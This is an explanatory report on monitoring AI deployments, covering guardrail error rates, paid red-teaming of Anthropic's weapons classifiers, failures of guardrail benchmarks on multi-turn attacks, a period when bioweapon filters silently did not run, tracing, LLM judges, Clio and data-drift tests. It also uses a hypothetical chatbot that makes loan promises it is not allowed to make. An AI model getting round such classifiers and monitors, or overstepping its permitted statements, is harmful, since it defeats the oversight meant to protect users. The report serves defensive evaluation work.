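Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Adding a second check works better because it adds information, and it can be slow because it examines only the small part of the traffic that the first check flags. When the first check uses the lower threshold, the two together catch more violations than the original check alone and wrongly flag a quarter as many conversations.

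The 77% is optimistic, though, because it is based on the second check being as accurate on the first check's false alarms as on any other sound conversation. Those false alarms are harder to judge because they look like violations. If the second check confirmed 30% of them, the share of correct flags would fall to 36%. It therefore helps if the two checks work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers.

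The software's response to a flag also matters. If the software ends the conversation, the lender stops 90 promises a week but leaves 499 customers without an answer. If it instead adds a sentence saying that only a full application can settle the matter, a false alarm does almost no harm, and the lender can accept that only 15% of flags are correct.

Published test results can hide this because test sets contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested a small classifier on 607 cases, of which 369 were violations. It missed 6 of those and wrongly flagged 1 of the 238 harmless cases, with an average delay of about 22 milliseconds. Nearly every flag in the test was correct. At the lender's base rate, the same error rates would produce about 98 correct flags and 210 wrong ones each week. One error in 238 cases is too few to estimate the false alarm rate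 precisely. The true rate could plausibly be above 2%, which would mean about 1,000 wrong flags a week.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic provides the most detailed figures of any laboratory, for classifiers designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems. They paid people to look for ways past each one and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single approach got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

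| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, much as in the lender's two-check example. The refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the scores were not acted on.

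The saving in computing is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on very few vulnerabilities: 13 in 695,000 attempts for the first system and 1 in 198,000 for the last. If the last system were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The refusal rate is much lower than in the 2025 system, although it rose from 0.036% to 0.050% in the final step.

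None of these numbers is a detection rate for real traffic. The 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly refused, since some of the refused queries may have deserved refusal. That limit is probably what a product team most wants to know. The closest figure to a detection rate comes from a test on about 7,000 exchanges collected from people trying to get past the filters. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, the best probe let attacks succeed in about 1.4% of the exchanges.

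### Independent comparisons

Other groups' tests of widely available guardrails show much worse results. *Conf-Guard* (2026) measured how many attacks Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, missed at different false refusal rates. The attacks ran over several turns, but the classifier judged prompts without the earlier conversation. It missed 99% of the attacks at a false refusal rate of 1%, 80% at 5%, 74% at 10% and 65% at 15%, with margins of error of up to about 10 points. The paper's own method, which reads replies as well as prompts, still missed 63% at a 5% false refusal rate.

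These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the attacks, the subjects and the ordinary traffic all differ. They do show that a vendor's detection rate describes only how the classifier performed on the vendor's test. None of these classifiers was trained to recognize a promise of a loan, and the lender would have to measure the same classifier again on its own conversations.

False alarm rates vary just as widely. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on legal material, including a set of cases based on the California Bar. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless cases on average, Llama Guard 4 flagged 63%, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 11%. Llama Guard 1, a small version of Google's ShieldGemma and a tool called LLM Guard flagged none. A check that never flags anything would also have a false alarm rate of zero, so the rate is meaningful only alongside the detection rate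 on the same material.

*SoK* (2025) compared guardrails on two measures of defence, averaged over nine kinds of attack, and on added delay, memory use and false alarms. No guardrail was best on all five. Prompt-Guard had the best overall score despite weak detection, while GuardReasoner defended better but was slower and raised more false alarms on ordinary requests. The overall score weights the five measures equally, which would suit few organisations. To avoid one wrongful promise, a bank might accept half a second of delay that a game company wouldn't.

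### Checks on agents' tool calls

Checks designed for text do not transfer well to actions. *StepGuard* (2026) found that language-model guardrails built to judge content generally performed poorly on agent benchmarks, particularly when the verdict depended on how the agent had used its tools over several steps. Guardrails built for agents were better at judging a whole task after the fact, but they weren't reliably better at judging single steps, which a guardrail must do to stop an action before it happens. StepGuard's own model, which is fairly small at 4 billion parameters, judged single steps with 84.8% accuracy, and the paper reports that it had the highest average step-level score among the agent guardrails compared.

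An accuracy of 85% would be a problem for an agent that takes many steps. If the check wrongly stopped 15% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, a task of ten harmless steps would have about an 80% chance of at least one wrongful stop. Benchmark steps are probably harder to judge than most real ones, so the rate of wrongful stops in practice should be lower, but a company would want to know that rate before letting the check halt its agents.

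According to Koch, *ToolSafe* (2026) reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, leaving about a third of them, while agents completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks. Guardrails rarely improve ordinary work. ToolSafe probably does so because it gives the agent feedback on a risky step, so the agent can try another way. *ToolSafe* also rules out two earlier designs for checking each call because their long chains of reasoning and verification take too much time.

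The lender's assistant has only a few tools, so fixed rules can cover most of what could go wrong with them. Coding agents can do much more, and often no check enforces their written rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written into instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control built into the tool.

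### What the number of blocks leaves open

The raw count from the study's automatic classifier had put the share at 16.6%, almost four times the true figure of 4.4%. The classifier found every rule that human reviewers judged to have a matching control, but only 35% of the rules it picked out had one.

A guardrail's weekly block count has the same defect, and the trend in the count is hardly easier to interpret. Suppose the lender's count rises from 589 to 800. The assistant may have got worse. If violations rose from 100 to 337 a week and the check stayed the same, it would flag 303 of them and 497 conversations without violations. The check may have got worse instead, since the count would also reach 800 if violations stayed at 100 and the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.4%. A third possibility is that only the mix of customers changed. If the check flags 4% of conversations about new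 loans and 0.5% of all others, an advertising campaign that raises the share of new-loan conversations from 19% to 31% would produce about the same increase.

Reviewing a sample of the blocked replies helps to show whether the assistant or the check has deteriorated. About 38% of the flags would be right if the assistant had deteriorated, and 11% if the check had. Counting conversations by subject shows whether the customer mix has changed. Finding missed violations still requires a separate sample of the replies that the check allowed.

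### When the check itself fails

A check is software, so it can crash, time out or lose its connection. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it will then fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, stopping everything.

The lender's assistant handles about 300 conversations an hour. If the output check is down for an hour and fails open, they all go unchecked and, at the 0.2% rate, fewer than one on average will contain a violation. If it fails closed, 300 customers get no answer. Failing open looks better for ordinary replies, as long as the software records which ones went unchecked so that someone can review them later. Failing closed makes more sense for the tool call that changes a payment date, because customers can wait an hour for a new date and a wrong change to someone else's account is harder to fix.

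The worst case is a check that lets everything through without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged traffic to review.

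Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Anthropic found no misuse among the 62 that would have given an attacker practical help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that the main worry is the likelihood of similar mistakes elsewhere, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time.

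If a dashboard shows only blocks, a check that has stopped running looks the same as a week without violations. The lender can tell them apart in two simple ways. It can count every verdict, including "allow", and compare the total with the number of requests. It can also send a test message that the check is known to block, say every hour, and raise an alarm if the message gets through. Neither works unless it takes the same route through the software as customers' messages.

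### A disputed case: chatbots' answers about voting

Outsiders can't always tell whether a safeguard was running. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of chatbots' answers to questions about voting. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The testers said they got similar results on the web version.

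Both statements could be true. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two measures on its website, Claude.ai: standing instructions on political neutrality, and a banner that directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Neither measure would correct a wrong registration deadline. The instructions concern neutrality, and Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that the banner appears in addition to the generated answer. So the answers could be equally wrong on both routes, even though the website also directed voters to a better source. How serious the errors were therefore depends partly on whether one judges the answer alone or everything shown on the screen.

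A provider's description of its safeguards may not show which ones apply to a given way of accessing the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that its generally released models ship with safeguards that include classifiers, whereas the banner is part of the website. OpenAI also put a safeguard in its product. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces that official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works now appears directly in ChatGPT. A company that rents the underlying model may not get the same data.

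De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, met the same difficulty in a separate test of six models in June 2026. They questioned five of the models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 71% were accurate and complete, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 89% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%. Meta's Muse Spark, the only model they questioned through its consumer chatbot, scored lowest, at 61%. This is weak evidence about safeguards, since the models differ in other ways, the researchers asked each question only once, and they chose ten states partly because the rules there had changed or were in dispute, but it gives no reason to assume that being a consumer version makes a chatbot accurate.

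A better test would ask one model the same questions through both routes on the same day, several times each, and use a list from the provider of the safeguards active on each route. The lender's assistant reaches the rented model through a developer interface, so before relying on the provider's safeguards, the lender should ask which of them cover that interface and then try some test violations there.

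## Logs, traces and sampled review

If the lender sends a test violation to its assistant and gets a harmless reply, the reply alone doesn't show what prevented the violation. It may have been the provider's safeguard, the lender's own check, or the model itself declining. To find out which, the lender needs a record of the steps between the test message and the reply.

Software produces records such as logs, metrics and traces. A log entry describes one event, such as "10:42:07, output check replaced a sentence". A metric is a number calculated over many events, such as replaced sentences per hour. Metrics take little storage and suit alarms, but they can't be used to recover the conversations they were calculated from. Traces let people follow a single request and calculate new metrics to answer later questions.

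### The trace of one request

The earlier customer's request about a €10,000 loan and a new payment date produced a trace, which is a tree of spans. A span is the timed record of one step, with a pointer to the step that started it. Here the spans cover a search of the lender's documents, a model call that proposes the new date, the tool call that makes the change, a second model call that drafts the reply, and each check.

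| Field | In this request | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that replied | A general model name, and the dated version behind it | Did the answers change because the provider changed the model? |
| Prompt version | Version 41 of the assistant's instructions | Did last Tuesday's edit cause the promises? |
| Retrieved documents | The loan conditions page, as of 3 March | Did the model misread the page, or was the page wrong? |
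| Tool call, arguments and result | Change payment date; customer number; the 15th; done | Did the assistant change the right account? |
| Guardrail decisions | Two checks allowed, the output check replaced a sentence | Did each check run, and which rule did it apply? |
| Human override | Two days later, an employee moved the date to the 20th | How often do staff have to correct the assistant? |
| Final answer | The text that the customer received | What did the lender tell the customer? |

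Human overrides are easy to leave out of logs because they happen later and often in other software. They also provide labels with little extra effort, since each one is a case where an employee looked at what the assistant did and disagreed.

The credit model needs a shorter record: the input values as the model received them, the model version, the score, the cut-off in force and any change by a loan officer. Without the cut-off, nobody can tell later whether approvals fell because the applicants were riskier or because someone moved the cut-off.

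A trace can show that the model received the correct loan conditions and still misstated them, but not why. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, notes that spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. *Traccia* therefore overstates what a trace can do when it presents the trace as a way to find the source of any policy violation or hallucination (a false statement that a model makes up).

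### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry publishes common field names for generative AI. If the lender used its own names instead, every dashboard and vendor tool would need a translation. The common names are still unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. Their status there is still "Development", and as of August 21 the repository had no official release.

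Some field names have already changed. For example, the provider field was `gen_ai.system` and is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the lender upgrades its tracing software and a dashboard still queries the old name, the chart will be empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tries to prevent this by telling existing tools to keep emitting the older version unless the user opts in to the new one.

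The conventions cover much of the table above, including both model names, the instructions, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. But they require only an identifier and a relevance score for a retrieved document, so if somebody edits the loan conditions page in April, the identifier in a March trace leads to the wrong text. The output field holds the messages that the model returned, which in this request means the draft with the promise in it. The customer never saw that draft, so an investigator who read only the output field would wrongly conclude that the lender had promised a loan.

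OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the field list on the project's main site, has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version, and none for guardrail decisions or human overrides. The list now points to a new repository, which may have added some since.

Others have defined their own guardrail fields. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* records the type of decision, the reason, the policy and its version, and whether the check changed the content. Microsoft also attaches each guardrail span to the model or tool call it protects. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from a group working on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), requires a record of only the rule that decided the outcome and whether the action was "allow" or "deny". Microsoft's fields would suit the lender's output check better, because it mostly rewrites sentences, which neither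 "allow" nor "deny" describes.

### How many conversations to read

If we guess that each trace takes 20 kilobytes, the assistant produces about one gigabyte a week. The lender can afford to store every trace but not to have people read them all.

Services with heavy traffic often keep only a sample of traces, which the software can choose either when a request starts or after it finishes. For choices made at the start, OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span begins, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model. Software that chooses then can't favour conversations in which a guardrail blocks the reply, because the block hasn't happened yet. Software that chooses after the request finishes can favour them, but it has to hold every trace until then.

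For reading, the sample size depends on how rare the problem is. If a share p of conversations contains the problem, the chance of finding at least one case among n randomly chosen conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

A problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations affects about five of the assistant's conversations a week. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of them, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

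By the same rule, if reviewers read 300 conversations and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 500 conversations a week.

Sampled review can catch more common problems. The lender's limit for loan promises is 1 per 1,000 conversations over four weeks. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random conversations in that time, which is about one person's full-time work, and raise an alarm if they find more than three promises. They would raise it about 85% of the time if the true rate were twice the limit, and about 7% of the time if it were half the limit.

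Reviewers can also focus on conversations where the problem is likely to occur. If 19% of conversations concern new loans and all the rare cases are among them, reviewers need to read 5,700 conversations instead of 30,000. But some cases may be elsewhere, because a customer who writes about a payment date may ask about a loan in the next sentence. Reviewers should therefore still sample some of the remaining traffic. To combine the two samples into one rate, the team has to weight each by the share of traffic it represents.

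### Letting a model do the reading

A language model can act as a judge and read all 50,000 conversations. It works like the policy-reading guardrail in the previous section, except that it runs afterwards, when no customer is waiting. OpenTelemetry has fields for a judge's score, label and explanation. The judge misses some problems and flags some conversations that have none, so its flag rate isn't the true rate of problems.

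Let p be the true rate, d the judge's detection rate and c its specificity, which is 1 minus the false alarm rate. The share it flags is then

q = dp + (1 − c)(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (d + c − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. If the judge flags 3% of conversations, with 80% detection and 98.5% specificity, the estimated share with a real problem is 0.015 / 0.785, or about 1.9%. In a week with 1,500 flags, that is roughly 955 conversations. The judge correctly flags 764 of them, misses 191 and wrongly flags 736 others.

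The estimate depends more on the specificity than on the detection rate. If the detection rate is between 70% and 90%, the estimate stays between 1.7% and 2.2%. But if the lender measured the specificity by having people check 1,000 sound conversations, which would take about 50 hours, the margin of error would be about 0.75 points either way, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 2.8%. If the judge flags fewer than 1.5% of conversations, the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that the measured specificity is wrong or out of date.

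The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires many real problems. With problems in 1.9% of conversations, people would have to read more than 5,000 random conversations to find 100. Engineers can write test cases instead, but those are probably easier to spot than real problems. The lender also needs to measure both rates again whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

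### Privacy against detail

A judge has to read the sentence "the loan won't be a problem" to decide whether it is a promise, but the same conversation contains the customer's income. OpenTelemetry leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of traces by default because they are sensitive and often large. A developer who needs them can record the text in the trace, which suits testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, the conventions recommend storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. The lender's engineers could then see timings and errors without seeing customers' words. The project plans to define a common format for that reference but hasn't yet done so.

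Reviewers can answer fewer questions when logs keep less detail. If the software masks all amounts of money, a reviewer can't notice that the assistant quoted the wrong instalment. If the lender deletes the text after 30 days and keeps only the verdicts, it can't run a better judge on last quarter's conversations. There are also legal requirements for how long to keep logs. Restricting access can also slow investigations, as Anthropic's privacy controls did when its engineers investigated faulty answers in 2025.

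Hashing only partly avoids the trade-off. Microsoft's guardrail record can include a hash of the input, a short code calculated from the text. An investigator can use it to confirm that the check read a particular message, without anyone storing the message. The hash protects a long message fairly well but not an eight-digit customer number, because anyone with a laptop can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match.

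### Clio

Anthropic addresses the conflict by having a model read the conversations and showing people only summaries of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to omit anything private. Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
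2. The software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group from a sample of its members, again omitting private details.
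5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, in a hierarchy and on a map that an analyst can explore.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the time, so a week of the lender's traffic would have cost about $24.

Clio can find patterns that reviewers would miss by reading conversations one at a time. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading a random sample would have passed them all. Grouped together, the conversations pointed to a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

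When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it skips two privacy protections, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts, because they need to know who committed a violation to act on it.

Clio is the wrong tool for finding the once-in-10,000 problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only patterns shared by many conversations, may miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It also puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. For the customer who asked about a loan and a payment date, the summary would leave out one of the two requests.

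### How well the model's reading matches people's

Clio's best-known accuracy figure, 94%, comes from a test by Tamkin and colleagues. They generated 19,476 artificial chats from a known set of topics and measured how many Clio put in the right category. Random guessing would have got 5% right. Real conversations are messier, so manual review is more informative. In Anthropic's manual review, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of the group Clio had put them in.

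Both figures concern topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which its 2024 tests did not cover. Neither figure helps the lender find out whether the assistant made a promise, because that is a question about behaviour.

Other comparisons are less direct. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, but this measures agreement between two automated systems, and averages over groups usually agree better than verdicts on single conversations. The disagreements were still useful because they showed that the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV, and caught only 31% of conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-play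 with sensitive themes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take and checked the estimates against times recorded in an earlier study of developers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that the two correlated but doesn't give the strength of the correlation.

Anthropic says more specifically that these errors tend to overstate problems. A model that must name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small. If the lender asked its judge "What did the assistant get wrong?", it could get 50,000 reported errors a week. Claude also tends to use severe labels, such as "overconfidence" for a correct answer without hedging. Anthropic advises giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option. To measure how common something is, it recommends using fixed categories rather than the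 sizes of Clio's groups, because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

The wording of the question also matters, and privacy makes bad wording hard to catch. In spring 2026, METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. They could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the results for one Oxford question because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased.

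The lender can do better than this because it is allowed to let a few trained employees read its conversations. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, but some human checking is clearly necessary here. Two employees could label the same few hundred conversations, including many that the judge flagged. The lender could then compare the judge's labels with each employee's, and the two employees' labels with each other. It should report detection rate and specificity rather than simple agreement, because if 1.9% of conversations have a problem, a judge that never flags anything would still match a perfect reviewer 98.1% of the time.

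### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the group descriptions from a test on 5,000 conversations, but Clio's protections have no formal guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats to show that a determined attacker can extract private details from a system with such layered protections. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring further protections, but considers such an attack too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with the data it was about to publish, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not assume a strong enough attacker. They have the stronger argument on guarantees, even if Anthropic is right that an attack is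 unlikely, because an audit of one release can't establish what a better attack would achieve on the next.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer such a guarantee. Their system, from Google, follows Clio's general design but satisfies differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, a differentially private method M must satisfy

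P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. In other words, the published result would have been almost equally likely without any given record. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it groups conversations and counts the keywords in each group. A model then writes the description from keywords that are common enough to survive the noise. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study that applies Urania to requests for images, points out that this protection doesn't depend on a model's ability to remove private details. The study adds that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones, although part of Urania's evaluation used language models, with the weaknesses described above.

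Urania supersedes Clio on privacy guarantees, and *SHIP* (2026), a later method for the same task, uses it as one of five baselines. Anthropic still uses the Clio design. Neither system would help the lender find rare problems, and in Urania's case the privacy guarantee is the reason. If the noise typically changes a count by 10, the count for a group of 500 conversations stays about the same, but five wrongful promises can't be distinguished from the noise. A method that hides the influence of any one conversation can't report that one conversation went badly wrong, so the lender still needs people or a judge with access to the text.

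## Detecting change in the incoming data

A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repaid, but it logs each application as soon as the credit model scores it. The earliest check it can run is therefore to compare this week's applications with those in the model's training data. Banks do this routinely to gain some assurance about a credit model before the outcomes are known, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*.

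### Three kinds of drift

Let X be an application and Y the outcome of the loan. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs, and it can be split in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, uses these factors to distinguish a third kind of change, label drift, from covariate drift and concept drift.

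| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | More self-employed people apply, and they repay as often as self-employed applicants always did |
| Label drift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Defaults rise, but defaulters and repayers each look as they did before |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | The same people apply, but those with irregular incomes default more often |

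Pure cases are rare, and label drift in particular usually changes P(X) and P(Y|X) as well. Suppose half of the borrowers who default, and 10% of those who repay, had a missed payment on file when they applied. If the default rate rises from 4% to 6%, the share of borrowers with a missed payment rises only from 11.6% to 12.4%, which is easy to miss, but the risk that such a borrower defaults rises from 17% to 24%.

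Terms for drift vary. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) write in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a change in P(Y|X) is usually called "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift" or "data drift". They use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution. A product that advertises concept drift detection may therefore compare only inputs.

Drift also differs in timing. It is abrupt if a new broker starts sending the lender hundreds of applications one Monday, and gradual if the broker's share grows over several months. It recurs if more people borrow for Christmas every December. A check that compares December with June will raise an alarm every year, so the lender would do better to compare December with the previous December.

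### The population stability index

The usual measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides a variable such as income into bands. If qⱼ is the share of reference applicants in band j, and pⱼ is the share this week, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

No term can be negative, because both factors always have the same sign. The index is zero only if every share is unchanged.

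| Income band | Reference | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| Highest | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |

The total is 0.084. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its customary thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. By that rule, the lender can ignore this week's shift.

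Yet the shift is far too large to be due to chance. If the population hasn't changed, n × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of cases and B the number of bands. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so 2,000 applications in five bands would give an average PSI of 4/2,000, or 0.002. PSI would exceed about 0.009 by chance in one week in a thousand.

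Small samples produce the opposite error. With ten bands and 50 cases, the average PSI is 9/50, or 0.18, even when nothing has changed. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the PSI exceeded 0.25 in about 24% of such samples. The lender could easily make this error if it computed a weekly PSI for each of 40 branches.

Potgieter and colleagues also object that with 500 cases and a true shift of 0.10, the index almost never reaches 0.25. That seems less of a problem, since an accurate index ought to stay near 0.10, and Lewis's rule calls only for an investigation at that level. They propose instead a chi-square measure whose thresholds depend on n and B, with a tolerance δ that sets how far any band's share may move before the change counts. Naming a tolerable shift is a good idea, but they recommend tying δ to the standard error of a band's share, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With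 their usual setting, 2,000 applications and five equal bands, δ is about 0.6 percentage points, and a movement of that size hardly matters to a lender. It would make more sense for the head of credit risk to choose the tolerance directly.

PSI is infinite if a band is empty in one of the two samples, so software has to merge bands or substitute a small number for the zero share. An index of 0.084 also means little to most managers. du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap instead, which is the sum, across bands, of the smaller of the two shares. Here the overlap is 88%, so matching the old distribution would mean moving 12% of this week's applicants to another band.

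### Tests without bands

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two samples' cumulative shares, which here are the shares of applicants who earn a given income or less. In the example, the two lowest bands hold 40% of the reference applicants but only 28% of this week's, a gap of 12 points. With 2,000 applications and a much larger reference sample, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 3 points one time in 20.

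A KS test doesn't require bands, but the values must have a natural order, so it can't be used for categories such as branch, online or phone. In large samples, it also flags differences too small to be worth investigating. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues with samples of 100,000, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test gives a 0.15% probability of a gap that large arising by chance.

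PSI and KS both examine one variable at a time. If incomes and loan sizes each keep their usual distribution, but the people asking for the largest loans are now those with the lowest incomes, neither will register a change. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole applications instead. It uses a function κ, called a kernel, that is close to 1 for two similar applications and close to 0 for two very different ones. Then

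MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 × average κ(old, new).

If old and new applications come from the same population, a new one resembles an old one as much as old ones resemble each other, and the result is near zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the software repeatedly shuffles the "old" and "new" tags and recalculates. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used no more than 1,000 new cases in *Failing Loudly*.

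Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. The lender takes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on half of the data and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be luck. This fits a result set out by Hinder and colleagues that data have no drift exactly when they are statistically independent of when they arrived. Anything that reveals the date will therefore count as drift, including an application number that goes up by one each time, so engineers have to remove such fields first.

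None of these tests works well on raw text or images, which have too many dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues got their best results by running the data through an existing classifier and testing its outputs for change. Their evidence comes from small images, but the method is easy to apply to other data. The lender could compare the distribution of the credit model's scores from week to week, or sort the assistant's conversations by subject and compare each subject's share over time.

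### A month without drift

Counting false alarms requires data in which nothing changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, made such data from Adult Income, a public collection of census records with 14 variables. Each of 30 simulated days was a random sample from the same records that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. In separate runs with 200 cases a day, Singh gradually raised people's ages over ten days and measured the share of those days on which each test gave an alarm. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

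| Test | False-alarm days of 30, at 50 cases a day | At 100 | At 200 | Days detected, ages up 10 years | Ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 66% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 68% | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The population stability index (PSI) was useless at 50 cases a day. It produced no false alarms with 300 or more cases, so the lender's 2,000 weekly applications are enough if the lender doesn't split them into smaller groups.

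Sampling noise explains only part of PSI's failure. At 150 cases, PSI gave false alarms on 12.2 of the 30 days, whereas the chi-square formula predicts an alarm on about one day in 160 for 14 variables with ten equal bands each. Nearly empty bands probably caused the extra alarms, because the census data contain rare categories and variables that are mostly zero. MMD may have missed a 20-year rise in age because age is only one of 14 variables and, unless someone rescales the data, variables with very large values, such as capital gains, dominate its measure of similarity.

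Singh also tested the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. In the main text, Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and a related kernel method, but also made them detect less drift. The appendix does not support this, because the corrected and uncorrected counts are identical for every method and sample size.

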